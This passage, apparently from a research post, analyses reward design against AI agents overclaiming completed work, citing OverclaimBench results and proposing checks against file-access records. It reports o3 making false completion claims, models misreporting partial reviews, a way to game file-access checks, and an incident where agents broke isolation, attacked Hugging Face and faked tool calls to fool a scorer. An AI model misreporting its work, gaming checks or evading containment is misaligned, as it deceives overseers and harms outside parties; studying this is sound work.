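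OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting it couldn't complete them. In the earlier calculation, this raises the value of an admission above 0. Without that reward or a penalty for rejected claims, a false claim has a higher expected reward than an admission if the judge credits any false claims at all. If an admission earns 0.05, the judge must credit more than 25% of them. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for rejected claims raises that threshold to 50%.

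The reward for admitting that a task is unfinished has to be small on tasks that the agent can complete. In the example, the work is worth 0.06, so an admission worth 0.07 would teach the agent to give up and say so. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because the agent has no work to skip, as long as it can't tell them apart from possible ones too easily.

This training may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing the training, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The training could still have lowered these rates, since there are no versions of the models without it for comparison. But learning to report an obstacle in an impossible task is different from learning to report one's own decision to stop partway through a long review.

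A more direct approach during training would be to check final reports the way OverclaimBench does, by comparing them with a record of the files the agent opened. An honest account of a partial review would keep its partial credit, while a report with a false claim or an undisclosed gap would lose some. The record would need to be stricter than the benchmark's, since an agent could learn to get every file counted as opened by running a single command that prints one line from each.

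The agent also must not be able to write the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to deceive the test's scorer. METR's investigation found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A judge that relies on the trajectory over the final message would have no defence against faked calls unless the environment kept its own log.
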